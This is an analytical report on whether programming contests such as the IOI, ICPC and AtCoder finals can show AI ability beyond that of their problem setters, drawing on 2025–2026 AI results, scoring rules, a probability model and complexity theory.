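# Programming contests as a test of AI: are they limited by the ability of the people who set the problems?

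## How contest problems are made and what AI systems have scored on them

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write programs to solve problems in timed contests. Each problem has a short statement, a description of the input and output, and limits on running time and memory. Contestants submit source code, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden test cases. Code style does not affect the score. A program gets full marks if it prints the right answers in time, and partial or no marks otherwise.

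The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main contest for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is its counterpart for university teams. The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the world's strongest individual programmers to Japan each year. AI systems built on large language models reached gold-medal level at the IOI and the ICPC in 2025, and systems from OpenAI have since solved every problem at one ICPC final and one AtCoder final. But people wrote those problems and knew the answers before any contestant read them, so a full score may show only that a machine has caught up with the people who set the problems. This report uses "the setters' ceiling" to mean the claim that a contest cannot show ability above that of the people who set it. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on how problems get into a contest.

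### From an idea to a contest problem

Problem C at the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025 is an example of what contestants are asked to solve. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini system solved it, describes the problem in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025). Liquid runs through a network of ducts into a set of reservoirs, and the contestant has to find the duct settings that fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct may be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and no program can try them all.

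The person who writes a contest problem, called the setter, must also write a reference solution, a program that finds the right answer for every input the rules allow. Suppose a contestant's program outputs 42 minutes as the shortest time needed to fill a certain network of ducts. The judge can mark that answer only if the reference solution has already established that 42 is the minimum.

Gemini's own solution gives an idea of what a program for problem C has to contain. Say that a setting *x* of the ducts fills reservoir *i* at the rate *f<sub>i</sub>(x)*, counted as a share of that reservoir's volume per minute. The slowest reservoir decides when the job is done, so the aim is to make the smallest of these rates as large as possible. Gemini's program attaches a priority value *w<sub>i</sub>* to each reservoir. For any fixed set of priorities it can find the best setting by dynamic programming,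 a technique that builds the answer for a large network out of the answers for its parts. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then connects this easier problem to the original one. Lin and Cheng explain the step in words; in symbols it comes to

$$\max_x \min_i f_i(x) = \min_w \max_x \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

with priorities that are non-negative and add up to one. On the right-hand side the program looks for the priorities under which even the best setting delivers the least. Plotted against the priorities, that quantity forms a bowl with no false bottoms, which makes the lowest point easy to find by ternary search: compare two points inside an interval, throw away the third of it that cannot hold the minimum, and repeat. With several priorities to choose, the program nests one search inside another. The code need not be long. The hard part is seeing that a question about pipes is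 a question about minimax.

Practice differs between committees, but the order of the steps can hardly vary because each step depends on the one before. Once the reference solution is written, testers try the problem before the contest to check its correctness and difficulty. A good tester writes a solution without looking at the setter's. If the two programs give the same output on thousands of inputs, both are probably right. Without that check, a bug in the reference solution would make the expected answers wrong, and the judge would reject correct submissions.

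Then the setters build the test data. Random inputs are not enough, so they must also include the largest cases the limits permit and cases designed to break plausible wrong approaches. To set the time limit, they time the reference solution, leave some margin for slower machines and clumsier code, and confirm that the obvious slow method still runs out of time. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA had to redo much of this checking when it collected 22,000 old problems as training material. The team gathered each problem's statement, limits, reference solutions and any official tests. It kept a problem only if programs known to be correct got the expected score and programs known to be wrong failed. It also ran freshly generated programs against the tests, since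 these can expose a malformed statement or a missing file that the reference solutions would not.

The committee's last step is to select a set of problems that separates the whole field, so it needs at least one problem for the weakest team and at least one that the strongest may not finish. The final scoreboard from Baku, published by ICPC (2025), shows that 138 of the 139 teams solved problem D and 138 solved problem L. Eight teams solved B and none solved C. Two solved G, both in the last half hour or so.

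A problem that nobody on the committee can solve drops out at the reference solution, before there is any test data to speak of. It has no expected outputs, and nobody can set a time limit for an algorithm that nobody has. A checker, meaning a program that decides whether an output is valid, or how good it is, without needing to know how it was found, would not save it in this kind of contest. A checker for the duct problem could work out how long a proposed setting takes to fill the reservoirs, but it could not tell whether a faster setting exists, and full marks are for the fastest. (Contests that score every valid answer on its quality escape this difficulty.)

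To pass this filter, a problem needs only one known solution. A problem that only its author solved can still be used if the other committee members can follow the proof and check the program. A setter can also spend weeks on a single problem, whereas teams in Baku had five hours for twelve.

### How the three contests score

IOI contestants work alone in two five-hour sessions on separate days. Each session has three problems worth 100 points each, for a total of 600 points. Setters split each problem into subtasks with different input limits, and a program earns the points for each subtask whose tests it passes, so a slow algorithm that handles only small inputs can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute. According to Ficek and colleagues' summary of the rules, roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold, the next sixth silver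 and the next quarter bronze. The gold cutoff therefore varies with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the contestants. It was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026.

Scoring is stricter at the ICPC World Finals, where a problem counts only if a submission passes every hidden test. Each team of three students shares one computer for five hours, and in 2025 there were twelve problems. Teams rank first by the number of problems solved and then by penalty time. Penalty time adds up the minute at which each solution was accepted, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong attempt at a problem the team went on to solve. The University of Tokyo came second with ten problems. Its acceptance times summed to 1,096 minutes, and one failed attempt at problem J raised its penalty time to 1,116. St. Petersburg State University won with eleven problems.

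AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs its finals in two divisions. The heuristic division sets open-ended tasks, in which every valid answer gets a score and the best possible score is unknown. The algorithm division requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems and ranks contestants by points. In 2026 it gave 12 human finalists seven hours to solve five problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor who goes by Psyho, said these problems take a lot of thought but are relatively easy to implement.

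The IOI, the ICPC and AtCoder's algorithm division each have a maximum score, and entrants who reach it cannot show further ability through their scores. Two entrants who solve all twelve ICPC problems can still differ in speed, but not in the number of problems solved.

### The AI results

AI systems' contest results improved quickly. At IOI 2024, an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, its successor beat all but five of the 330 human contestants and every other AI entrant (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). The first perfect score came within weeks, at the ICPC final in Baku (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The table lists the main results from live contests, where the system worked on the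 problems while people were competing on them.

| Date | Contest | AI system and score | Best human | Supervision | Resources | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | IOI | OpenAI: sixth against 330 contestants | First place | Official online AI track | Ensemble of general models; five hours a day, 50 submissions per problem | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI: 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | ICPC's own judge, in an AI track | GPT-5 and an experimental model; code sandbox, no internet; computation not stated | The Decoder |
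| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Remote, under the organisers' guidance | Several agents with terminals; computation not stated | Lin and Cheng |
| July 2026 | AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division | OpenAI: 5 of 5 (8,300 points) | 4,300 points | Exhibition match at the finals | One model with a small harness; no internet; computation not stated | The Decoder |
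| August 2026 | IOI | NVIDIA: 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 | None; unofficial | Up to 760 GPUs; no internet | Ficek and colleagues |

#### ICPC 2025

Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on OpenAI's entry, described it in a post, most of which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. The system received the same PDF of problems as the students, and OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems. Another OpenAI researcher, Ahmed El-Kishky, later confirmed that the models could compile and run their code but had no internet access. VentureBeat quotes another part of the post, in which OpenAI says it competed on site in an official AI track, with the same five hours and the same judging as the human teams.

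Some press accounts say OpenAI competed under "the same conditions as students", which is an overstatement. The problems, time limit and judging were the same, but the hardware was not. Each team of three students shared one computer, while the number OpenAI used is unknown. A commenter on a post by jonathanirvings, a user of the contest site Codeforces, quotes a statement that the OpenAI team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

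Gemini competed remotely under somewhat different arrangements, starting ten minutes after the teams. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised their work in light of all the attempts. Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its combined time of 677 minutes would have placed it second, far ahead of Tokyo, whose combined time for the same number of problems was 1,116 minutes. Lin and Cheng note that ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, process or model behind them. The evidence that the programs work is strong, because they had to pass hidden tests. Claims about how the programs were produced rest on the company's word, as does most of what OpenAI has said about its own entry.

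Both systems solved problem C, Gemini within its first half hour. No university team solved it, a fact that featured prominently in the publicity. But only four teams in Baku submitted anything for C, once each. Problem G drew 31 submissions, 16 of them from a single University of Illinois team that never got it accepted. A team that sees nine more promising problems is right to leave the tenth alone. No team solved C in five hours with eleven other problems to do, but the scoreboard doesn't show that the best students could not have solved it.

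OpenAI needed nine submissions to solve one of the twelve problems, and it is unclear which one. Rohaninejad calls it the hardest but does not name it. The Decoder's 2026 article says that no human team solved it, which could only mean C. But comments from Codeforces users who had looked at OpenAI's results point away from C. One complained that the system had supposedly solved C before L, one of the two easiest problems, and another wondered whether the public version of GPT-5 could really solve C "as OpenAI claims". If GPT-5 solved C early, C was not the problem that the experimental model solved last. G, which two human teams solved, therefore seems likelier, but anonymous comments are weak evidence, and the official scoreboard can't be used to check because it doesn't list AI entrants.

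#### AtCoder 2026

OpenAI stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when, according to Understanding AI, its models were not good enough to compete there. In July 2026 its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, listed as tour1st. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to scale up test-time compute, the computation used while solving a problem. He added that it could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event and employs Minaiev, but the match took place in public, with the human finalists working on the same problems.

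The system solved problems A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had not solved D or E despite several attempts at them. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before, and that in past contests the system usually solved every problem within an hour.

The problems that no finalist solved were different ones, C and E. The system solved C fairly quickly but was stuck for three hours on D, which at least one finalist solved. Something similar happened in Baku, where C was among the problems Gemini solved early. The problems that are hard for a strong human in a few hours only partly overlap with those that are hard for one of these systems, so "harder than anything a human solved" is an ambiguous description of a machine's result.

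#### IOI 2026

The most recent result comes from the best-documented system. IOI 2026 took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 participants, and Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points. During the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their own system on the same problems before they were made public, and it scored 535.4. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set.

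The run fell 64.6 points short of a perfect score, more than half the value of a problem. The IOI did not supervise it or include it in the rankings, so outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's account of how the team kept to the rules. The team accepted the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once, and the paper states that this was not a comparison on equal resources.

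Most of that hardware went into generating and sorting candidates. The team calls the procedure GenCorrect, and it works in five rounds, one problem at a time:

1. The model writes 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. It groups the remaining programs by similarity and picks ten that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. It submits the ten, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
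4. It keeps the best score so far on every subtask, and feeds the scores and three of the earlier programs back to the model, which then starts the next round.

Five rounds of ten submissions use exactly the 50 allowed. For the live contest, the team enlarged the last round to 1,000 candidates, for a total of about 1,800 programs per problem. To choose the final ten, the model built its own substitute for the setters' test data, without having their reference solution. It wrote programs to generate and validate test inputs until it had 100 valid ones. The system ran every candidate on these inputs and ranked the candidates with a scoring script the model had also written.

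The team even gave up some quality per attempt to get more attempts. It stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut its single-sample score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% but made generation 3.7 times as fast. Repeated attempts raised the IOI 2025 score of the team's general-purpose large model from 304 points with one sample to 502 after five rounds of GenCorrect. On ICPC 2025, where the judge reports only pass or fail, the same procedure levelled off at an average of 9.6 problems out of twelve. Subtask scores help anyone who can make good use of 50 submissions, and they seem to help this system a great deal.

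A single live run can be lucky, so it helps that the team afterwards ran the standard procedure five times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average is higher than Xu Qiwen's score, though the worst run fell about three points below it. A fair reading is that the system usually beats the top human. Even its best run was more than 54 points short of the full 600, and these results don't suggest that IOI problems have become too easy to tell such systems apart.

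Other laboratories appear to have published nothing from IOI 2026 as of early October. The Decoder had expected OpenAI to take part, and OpenAI may have results it has not released.

#### Results after the fact

More of the scores come from companies and researchers running their systems on old contests. Google says that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think similar to the one in Baku also reaches gold level on the ICPC finals of 2023 and 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported gold-level scores on IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025 for its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The smaller of NVIDIA's two models, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 468 points on IOI 2025 with GenCorrect, also above the gold line.

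These results deserve less weight than the live ones. Once a contest is over, its problems and solutions spread across the internet and into training data. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 problems and any duplicates of them from the material they added, but they started from existing models and used other companies' models as teachers, and they did not control what those models were trained on. Developers can also adjust a system until it does well on an old contest, as this team openly did with IOI 2025 when preparing for 2026. The scores are still useful for showing that smaller models can now reach gold level at the IOI, provided that someone pays for the repeated attempts.

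The next ICPC World Finals was planned for 15–20 November 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but the official ICPC site now lists it for 4–9 April 2027. Until then, Baku remains the latest World Finals that any AI system has entered.

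## The view that a perfect score shows nothing above the setters

OpenAI's system outscored every team in Baku, but it did not outscore the people who wrote the problems, since they had all twelve answers before the contest began. The setters' ceiling starts from that observation. Written out as an argument, it has five steps:

1. The setters of every contest problem know a solution to it before any contestant reads it.
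2. If nobody on the committee can solve a proposed problem, the committee drops it.
3. A contest therefore contains only problems that people have solved.
4. A full score shows that an entrant can solve the problems in the contest, and nothing more.
5. A full score therefore shows only mastery of tasks that people have solved, and it cannot show ability above that of the setters.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, because the judge needs a reference solution. Setters often have the solution in prose as well as code. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) draws on problems from regional ICPC contests and a programming course at the National University of Singapore. Each problem came with the full official tests and an editorial, in which the setter or a tester explains the solution.

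The argument is weakest at the end of step 5. Someone who does in five hours what took a committee weeks has surely shown something, even if the committee solved the problems first. A defender of the view therefore has to say which kind of ability they mean, and the best choice is range, meaning which problems someone can solve given plenty of time. "The setters" also has to mean the whole committee, since no single member need be able to solve every problem. On those two readings, the view makes the modest claim that a full score never proves the entrant can solve something the committee can't, which is hard to deny.

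This view is only about what contests can reveal, so it sets no limit on what machines can do. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *About FrontierMath* that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, for instance on the unit distance problem. Someone who holds the view can accept that report, because the evidence came from outside contests.

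### Two different ceilings

Any test with a maximum score has a score ceiling, because an entrant who reaches the maximum can't show any further ability. This follows from the marking scheme, whoever wrote the questions. For example, a spelling test of twenty common words can't rank two novelists. People often confuse this score ceiling with the setters' ceiling, which is a stronger claim about the people who write the test, namely that no committee could fix the problem by writing a better test of the same kind.

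Either ceiling can matter when the other doesn't. The novelists got full marks on the spelling test, but their teacher could easily have picked harder words, so the test didn't come close to the limit of the teacher's knowledge. At IOI 2026, NVIDIA's system beat the best contestant without reaching full marks, so the score ceiling did not limit its result. But the setters, who do not compete, had full solutions to all six problems. Beating the best contestant is therefore not the same as outdoing the setters, and the argument above applies to that score as much as it would to a perfect one.

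The word "superhuman" adds to the confusion. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that AI systems count as superhuman on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing systems) when they beat the average human accuracy. Such a system can still know less than whoever wrote the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a set of very hard academic questions written by experts, makes the more careful claim that a high score "would suggest expert-level capabilities on closed-ended academic questions", which puts the system level with the experts but not above them.

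### A full score in numbers

Some invented numbers show how the score ceiling works. Let an entrant of ability *a* solve a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

Chess ratings use the same curve. An entrant whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and every further 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten. Codeforces defines problem difficulty in a similar way, so a participant rated 2600 should solve a 2600 problem half the time (tem_shett, 2020, *Setting problem difficulties*). Curves like this belong to item response theory, the statistics of test questions, which *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers* (2009) applied to programming contests.

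An imaginary contest has ten problems of difficulty 2800 and two of difficulty 3500. If the results on the problems are independent, the chance of a full score is the product of the twelve probabilities of success. The last column adds a thirteenth problem, of difficulty 4500.

| Ability (invented) | Chance of solving all twelve | Chance of solving all thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| 3300 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
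| 3500 | 0.21 | under 0.001 |
| 3900 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 4300 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 5000 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

A full score puts a lower bound on an entrant's ability but no upper bound. An entrant of ability 3300 would solve all twelve problems about three times in a hundred, and one at 3900 would be about 24 times as likely to do so, so a full score is good evidence of an ability above 3300. But a full score is only 1.02 times as likely at 5000 as at 4300, so it is almost no evidence for the higher of those two abilities.

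If the contest were repeated, an entrant would get ten full scores in a row about 12% of the time at ability 3900, 80% at 4300 and over 99% at 5000. Such a run would be fairly strong evidence against 3900, but would barely separate 4300 from 5000. Adding one well-chosen hard problem separates them better. With the thirteenth problem in the set, an entrant at 4300 gets everything right about a quarter of the time, and one at 5000 nearly always does. Whether the setters' ability limits the test depends on whether any committee could both write and solve a problem at 4500, which can't be settled by a formula.

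A score below the maximum can be just as uninformative if no problem lies near the entrant's level. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a case from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of six problems. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had ever solved, so systems of quite different strength would all have solved the same number.

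In a real contest, even the lower bound is vaguer than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the table puts all entrants and all problems on one scale, but in Baku and at AtCoder the problems that the humans failed to solve were not always the ones that the machines had trouble with. Second, the table gives every problem the same curve. greateric, a Codeforces user, points out that some problems are "hit or miss", so success on them depends less on rating than it does on standard problems.

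### Who holds the view

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about programming contests. Papers that propose new benchmarks come closest, but they claim less.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, propose to test AI on questions that nobody has answered yet. They complain that "Many existing benchmarks consist of problems already solved by humans", which is step 3 almost word for word, but they draw a different conclusion. They accept that exams can be difficult, but object that exams are unrealistic, because nobody needs an answer that is already known, and that attempts to make them harder take them further from what people ask. They don't discuss whether an exam can show more ability than its setters have.

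Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025) object in *FrontierCS* to how contests are scored. They contrast their open-ended tasks with "tasks with known optimal solutions" and observe that "most contest problems admit a single optimal solution" and are marked pass or fail. Such marking can't credit a good but imperfect answer, and for many real problems in computer science nobody knows a practical way to find the best one. In *Open-ended Code Generation Challenges for Evolving Intelligence*, the slides for a talk on the project, Mang gives the score ceiling as another motive, saying that language models now "saturate real exams and exam-style benchmarks". Several of the people behind FrontierCS have set contest problems, and they do not call setters a limit on what a contest can measure.

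Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, come closest to a claim about people. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual ways of building benchmarks no longer register progress. One of its possible causes is that "Humans cannot reliably generate frontier questions." They reason that a useful question has to defeat current models most of the time, have a well-defined right answer, and take a person only reasonable effort to write. As models improve, only questions at or beyond the edge of human expertise still defeat them, and those take far more effort to write. This problem is one of supply, and an easy source of hard questions with known answers would solve it. Such a source would not remove the setters' ceiling, because step 1 would still hold for every question it produced.

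Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that Olympiad questions don't compare to research questions, which can take nine years rather than nine hours. She quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Riehl is comparing contests with research and doesn't discuss the setters. A defender of the view could still use Buzzard's story, because he had done about as well as the contest allowed and knew how little that meant outside it.

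### Shared techniques and large archives

A defender can also argue that the time limit restricts what setters can ask. A team in Baku had five hours for the whole set, so each problem needed a solution that a contestant might reach within an hour or two, using techniques that contestants already know. Problem C, about ducts and reservoirs, fits this description, since Gemini's solution used only textbook techniques.

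Contests have drawn on this common stock for decades, and most of the old problems and their solutions are public. AI systems can learn from far more of them than a person can. The 22,000 problems that Ficek and colleagues collected come from online platforms and from two decades of contests in 16 families of competitions. A person solving one a day would need sixty years to finish. The team then had another company's model write 1.2 million worked solutions, with extra ones for the harder problems, and trained its smaller model to imitate them.

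Imitation alone raised the smaller model's single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7%, and its score on ICPC 2025 from 16.9% to 47.3%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and earned a reward for each program that passed all the tests, added less than two points to the IOI score. So one can read a high contest score as a measure of how thoroughly a system has learned methods that people worked out. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

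The figures don't prove quite that much, because the worked solutions passed on the skill of the model that wrote them as well as the content of the archive, and the experiment can't separate the two. The team's larger model, which started out much stronger, gained only about five points on IOI 2025 from similar training. It may already have learned much of the archive, or its strength may have come from something else.

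This argument is different from the worry that systems have memorised the answers. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) raises that worry about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose standing relative to human contestants varied sharply across three IOI tasks. The tasks and their published solutions were all older than the model's training cutoff, so it might have seen them. Memorised answers can't explain the live results of 2025 and 2026, because the problems were new, but a stock of techniques can, since it is just as useful on new problems.

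A new contest problem is also sometimes close to one that researchers have already studied. A commenter on a Codeforces post by Um_nik describes reading the hardest problem of a Latin American ICPC regional and thinking its setting was so classic that there must be research on it, which a language model could recall. The setters' editorial did mention papers about the problem. The commenter had not tried the problem on a model, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

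How well the argument holds depends on which skill a problem demands. *The Reason You are Bad at Codeforces* (2024), a personal post on a Purdue University site, divides contest skill into observation (finding a non-obvious property of the problem), technique (applying a known algorithm) and implementation (coding and debugging fast). A big archive supplies technique directly and offers plenty of practice at implementation, but it is doubtful whether it supplies observation. The defender has to claim that observations repeat too, so that the insight a new problem needs resembles one that some older problem needed. That is very likely true of routine problems, but much less obvious for the two or three hardest in a World Finals, which matter most to the dispute.

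### Why setters don't just write harder problems

One reply is that setters could write harder problems, as some contestants have proposed. The Codeforces user amsen suggested moving every division of the site's contests up a level, arguing that strong models still did badly in the top one. That argument is weaker now, but setters can still raise the difficulty. At AtCoder's 2026 finals, OpenAI's system was stuck for hours on two problems.

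Time limits help keep setters from making contest problems much harder. *AetherCode* (2025) notes that Codeforces rounds have five to seven problems in two to three hours, which leaves few problems that need long and complex programs. Setters also have to rank the contestants. According to *AutoCode*, a study of language models as problem setters, they must "calibrate complexity beyond the reach of most competitors", meaning human competitors. A problem that no human solves doesn't help with the ranking, and it takes the place of one that might. After the 2025 World Finals, the Codeforces user chenjb complained that the team in fourth place, which won gold, had solved as many problems as the team in seventeenth, which won nothing, and almost the same ones, though he admitted that he had not read the problems. A committee that takes this complaint seriously will add problems of medium difficulty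 before it adds another extremely hard one.

Neither obstacle depends on the setters' ability. A committee writing for machines could allow a month instead of five hours, without having to rank students. But it would still need a reference solution for every problem, and this is where the setters' ability limits the test. Harder problems raise the score ceiling, but someone on the committee has already solved each one.

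Setters could instead look for problems that are manageable for them but not for machines. Some already do, mainly to stop people cheating in online rounds. Another commenter on Um_nik's post says that some Codeforces coordinators reject problems that AI can solve, though ADIL_VSS, who has coordinated a round, says the site's rules don't require this. A comment on a post by chromate00 mentions a contest whose setters published an "Anti-LLM report" on its design. But this kind of filter finds gaps in current models, and those gaps can close quickly. Humanity's Last Exam used the same filter, rejecting any question that the models of the day could answer, yet the best score on it rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release, according to Nie and colleagues.

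Contest problems have had a similar history. In mid-2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) presented 235 problems from past IOIs and ICPC World Finals as the hardest test of its kind, and the best model solved 15.9% of them. By September, OpenAI's system had solved every problem in a new World Finals set. The comparison is loose, because the earlier result came from a small public model that had only one attempt at each problem. But a committee that needs a year to prepare a contest can't count on its hardest problem still being hard for AI by the time the contest is held.

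The remaining question is how the cost of a problem grows with its difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a small economic model. They write the power of a question to tell the best systems apart as

$$\phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best systems, and *φ* is a curve that peaks where the two are equal. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become. Leaks raise it, but so does tuning a system to the format and style of a test. A brand-new contest problem can therefore have a high *z*, which is the argument from shared techniques in one letter.

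In this model, better experts write harder questions, and the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. As *c* goes up, each useful question costs more. Esposito and Zhang assume this accelerating cost. Their data from the labour platform micro1 on the premium paid for scarce expert judgement make the assumption reasonable but don't establish the shape of the curve. As an indication of the cost, Marro and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred research-level mathematics problems that reportedly took research mathematicians months of work.

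A steep price becomes a ceiling imposed by the setters only if expert quality has a maximum, so that no amount of money buys a question beyond what the best person alive can write. Where that maximum lies depends on whether people can set harder problems than they could solve as contestants. The only figures that bear on this come from machines. Marro and colleagues had eight language models write mathematics questions for one another, and admitted a question only if its author's own answer survived criticism from all the others. Models that were better at setting questions tended to be better at solving them, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but some were noticeably better at one than the other. GPT-4o, for example, ranked higher as a setter than as a solver. This is weak evidence about human committees, because the study covered only eight models and its setting score also rewarded spotting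 mistakes in other models' answers. It does count against the assumption that a setter's own solving ability fixes how hard a problem they can write.

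## The view that contests can show more than their setters can do

Having a solution to a problem does not prove the ability to solve it, though the case for the setters' ceiling assumes it does. A setter may have reached the solution by a route that was closed to the contestants, in which case contestants who solve the problem have done something the setter never did.

"Beyond the setters" can mean at least four things. A contestant might:

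- solve a problem faster than the setters could;
- solve, from the statement alone, a problem that its setter made by working backwards from an idea;
- solve a problem that members of the committee tried and failed to solve;
- find a better solution than the reference solution.

Of the four senses in which a contest could show more than its setters can do, speed is the easiest to grant. Comparing a contestant's time with a setter's weeks of work isn't quite fair, though, because the setter also spends those weeks inventing the problem, proving the method and building the tests. A fairer comparison would be with a tester who is timed and gets only the problem statement, but the Baku scoreboard doesn't include testers. Even a fair win on speed wouldn't refute the claim that setters' ability limits what a contest can show, because its defenders make that claim about range and leave time out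 of it. The other three senses challenge the claim more.

### Knowing an answer without being able to find it

Suppose a sequence starts with 0 and 2, and each new number is four times the last one minus the one before it. The sequence runs 0, 2, 8, 30, 112. For any two neighbours, the sum of their squares divided by one more than their product is exactly 4. For 30 and 112, that is 13,444 divided by 3,361. If the sequence starts with 0 and 3 instead, and the multiplier is nine, it runs 0, 3, 27, 240, and the same calculation always gives 9.

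Anyone who plays with these sequences will soon suspect that the quotient is always a perfect square. They can then throw the sequences away and pose the bare question: if *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*² exactly, show that the quotient is a square. This was problem 6 at the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its author may have found it in some quite different way, but it shows how much a setter can hide. The contestant sees no sequences and has to rediscover them, more or less as follows:

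1. Call the quotient *k* and suppose that *a* is at least as large as *b*. Then *a* solves the quadratic equation *x*² − *kbx* + (*b*² − *k*) = 0.
2. The two solutions of that equation add up to *kb*, so the other one is *kb* − *a*, which is a whole number.
3. The two solutions multiply to *b*² − *k*, so the other one also equals (*b*² − *k*)/*a*, which is smaller than *a*.
4. The other solution cannot be negative, because then the quotient would not be positive.
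5. Replace *a* with this smaller number and repeat. Whole numbers cannot shrink forever without going below zero, so one of the pair eventually reaches zero. If *c* is the number left over, the quotient is *c*² divided by 1, a perfect square.

Starting from 112 and 30, the steps lead to 8, then 2, then 0, which is the original sequence in reverse. Generating the sequence upwards takes only multiplication and subtraction. That gives the setter a conjecture but not yet a proof. Still, someone who already has the sequence knows which step to try.

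Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, turns the gap between posing and solving into a story about the young Gauss and his teacher. Professor Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss with problems that Gauss can't solve, but he must be able to show the class an answer afterwards. Whether he can do it depends on open questions in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are all consistent with what mathematicians can prove:

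- In Algorithmica, every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, so Grouse has no chance.
- In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are themselves hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month.
- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily pose problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either.
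- In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, Grouse can choose an answer first and build the problem around it, so he wins.

Something like the setters' ceiling does hold in Heuristica, where the difficulty of a problem depends on how much work went into finding it. In Pessiland, a contest committee would have to throw away Grouse's best problems because it would have no reference solutions for them. The ceiling fails in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, where Grouse can know the answer to a problem that he could never have solved. Impagliazzo thought that Cryptomania was, as far as anyone knew, the closest of these worlds to the real one. He warned against taking this for granted, and nobody has proved it since.

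Grouse's trick doesn't carry over directly to a programming contest. He needs one answer to one question, whereas a contest setter needs a program that works for every input the rules allow. The setter therefore has to hide an idea, such as the downward step in the 1988 problem, and there is no theorem about how well people can do this.

Contestants know that a solution exists, which researchers usually don't, and a defender of the ceiling might argue that this makes contest problems easier. In theory the guarantee need not help much. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, consider problems whose answers, if they exist, are quick to check. They show that if some way of generating such problems makes them hard on average, then there is also a way that makes them hard on average and guarantees that each has an answer. The second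 way may produce quite different problems, so the theorem doesn't establish that any particular problem stays just as hard once a solver learns that it has an answer. Contestants also know that the solution runs within the time limit, and they can often tell from the largest permitted input roughly how fast it has to be.

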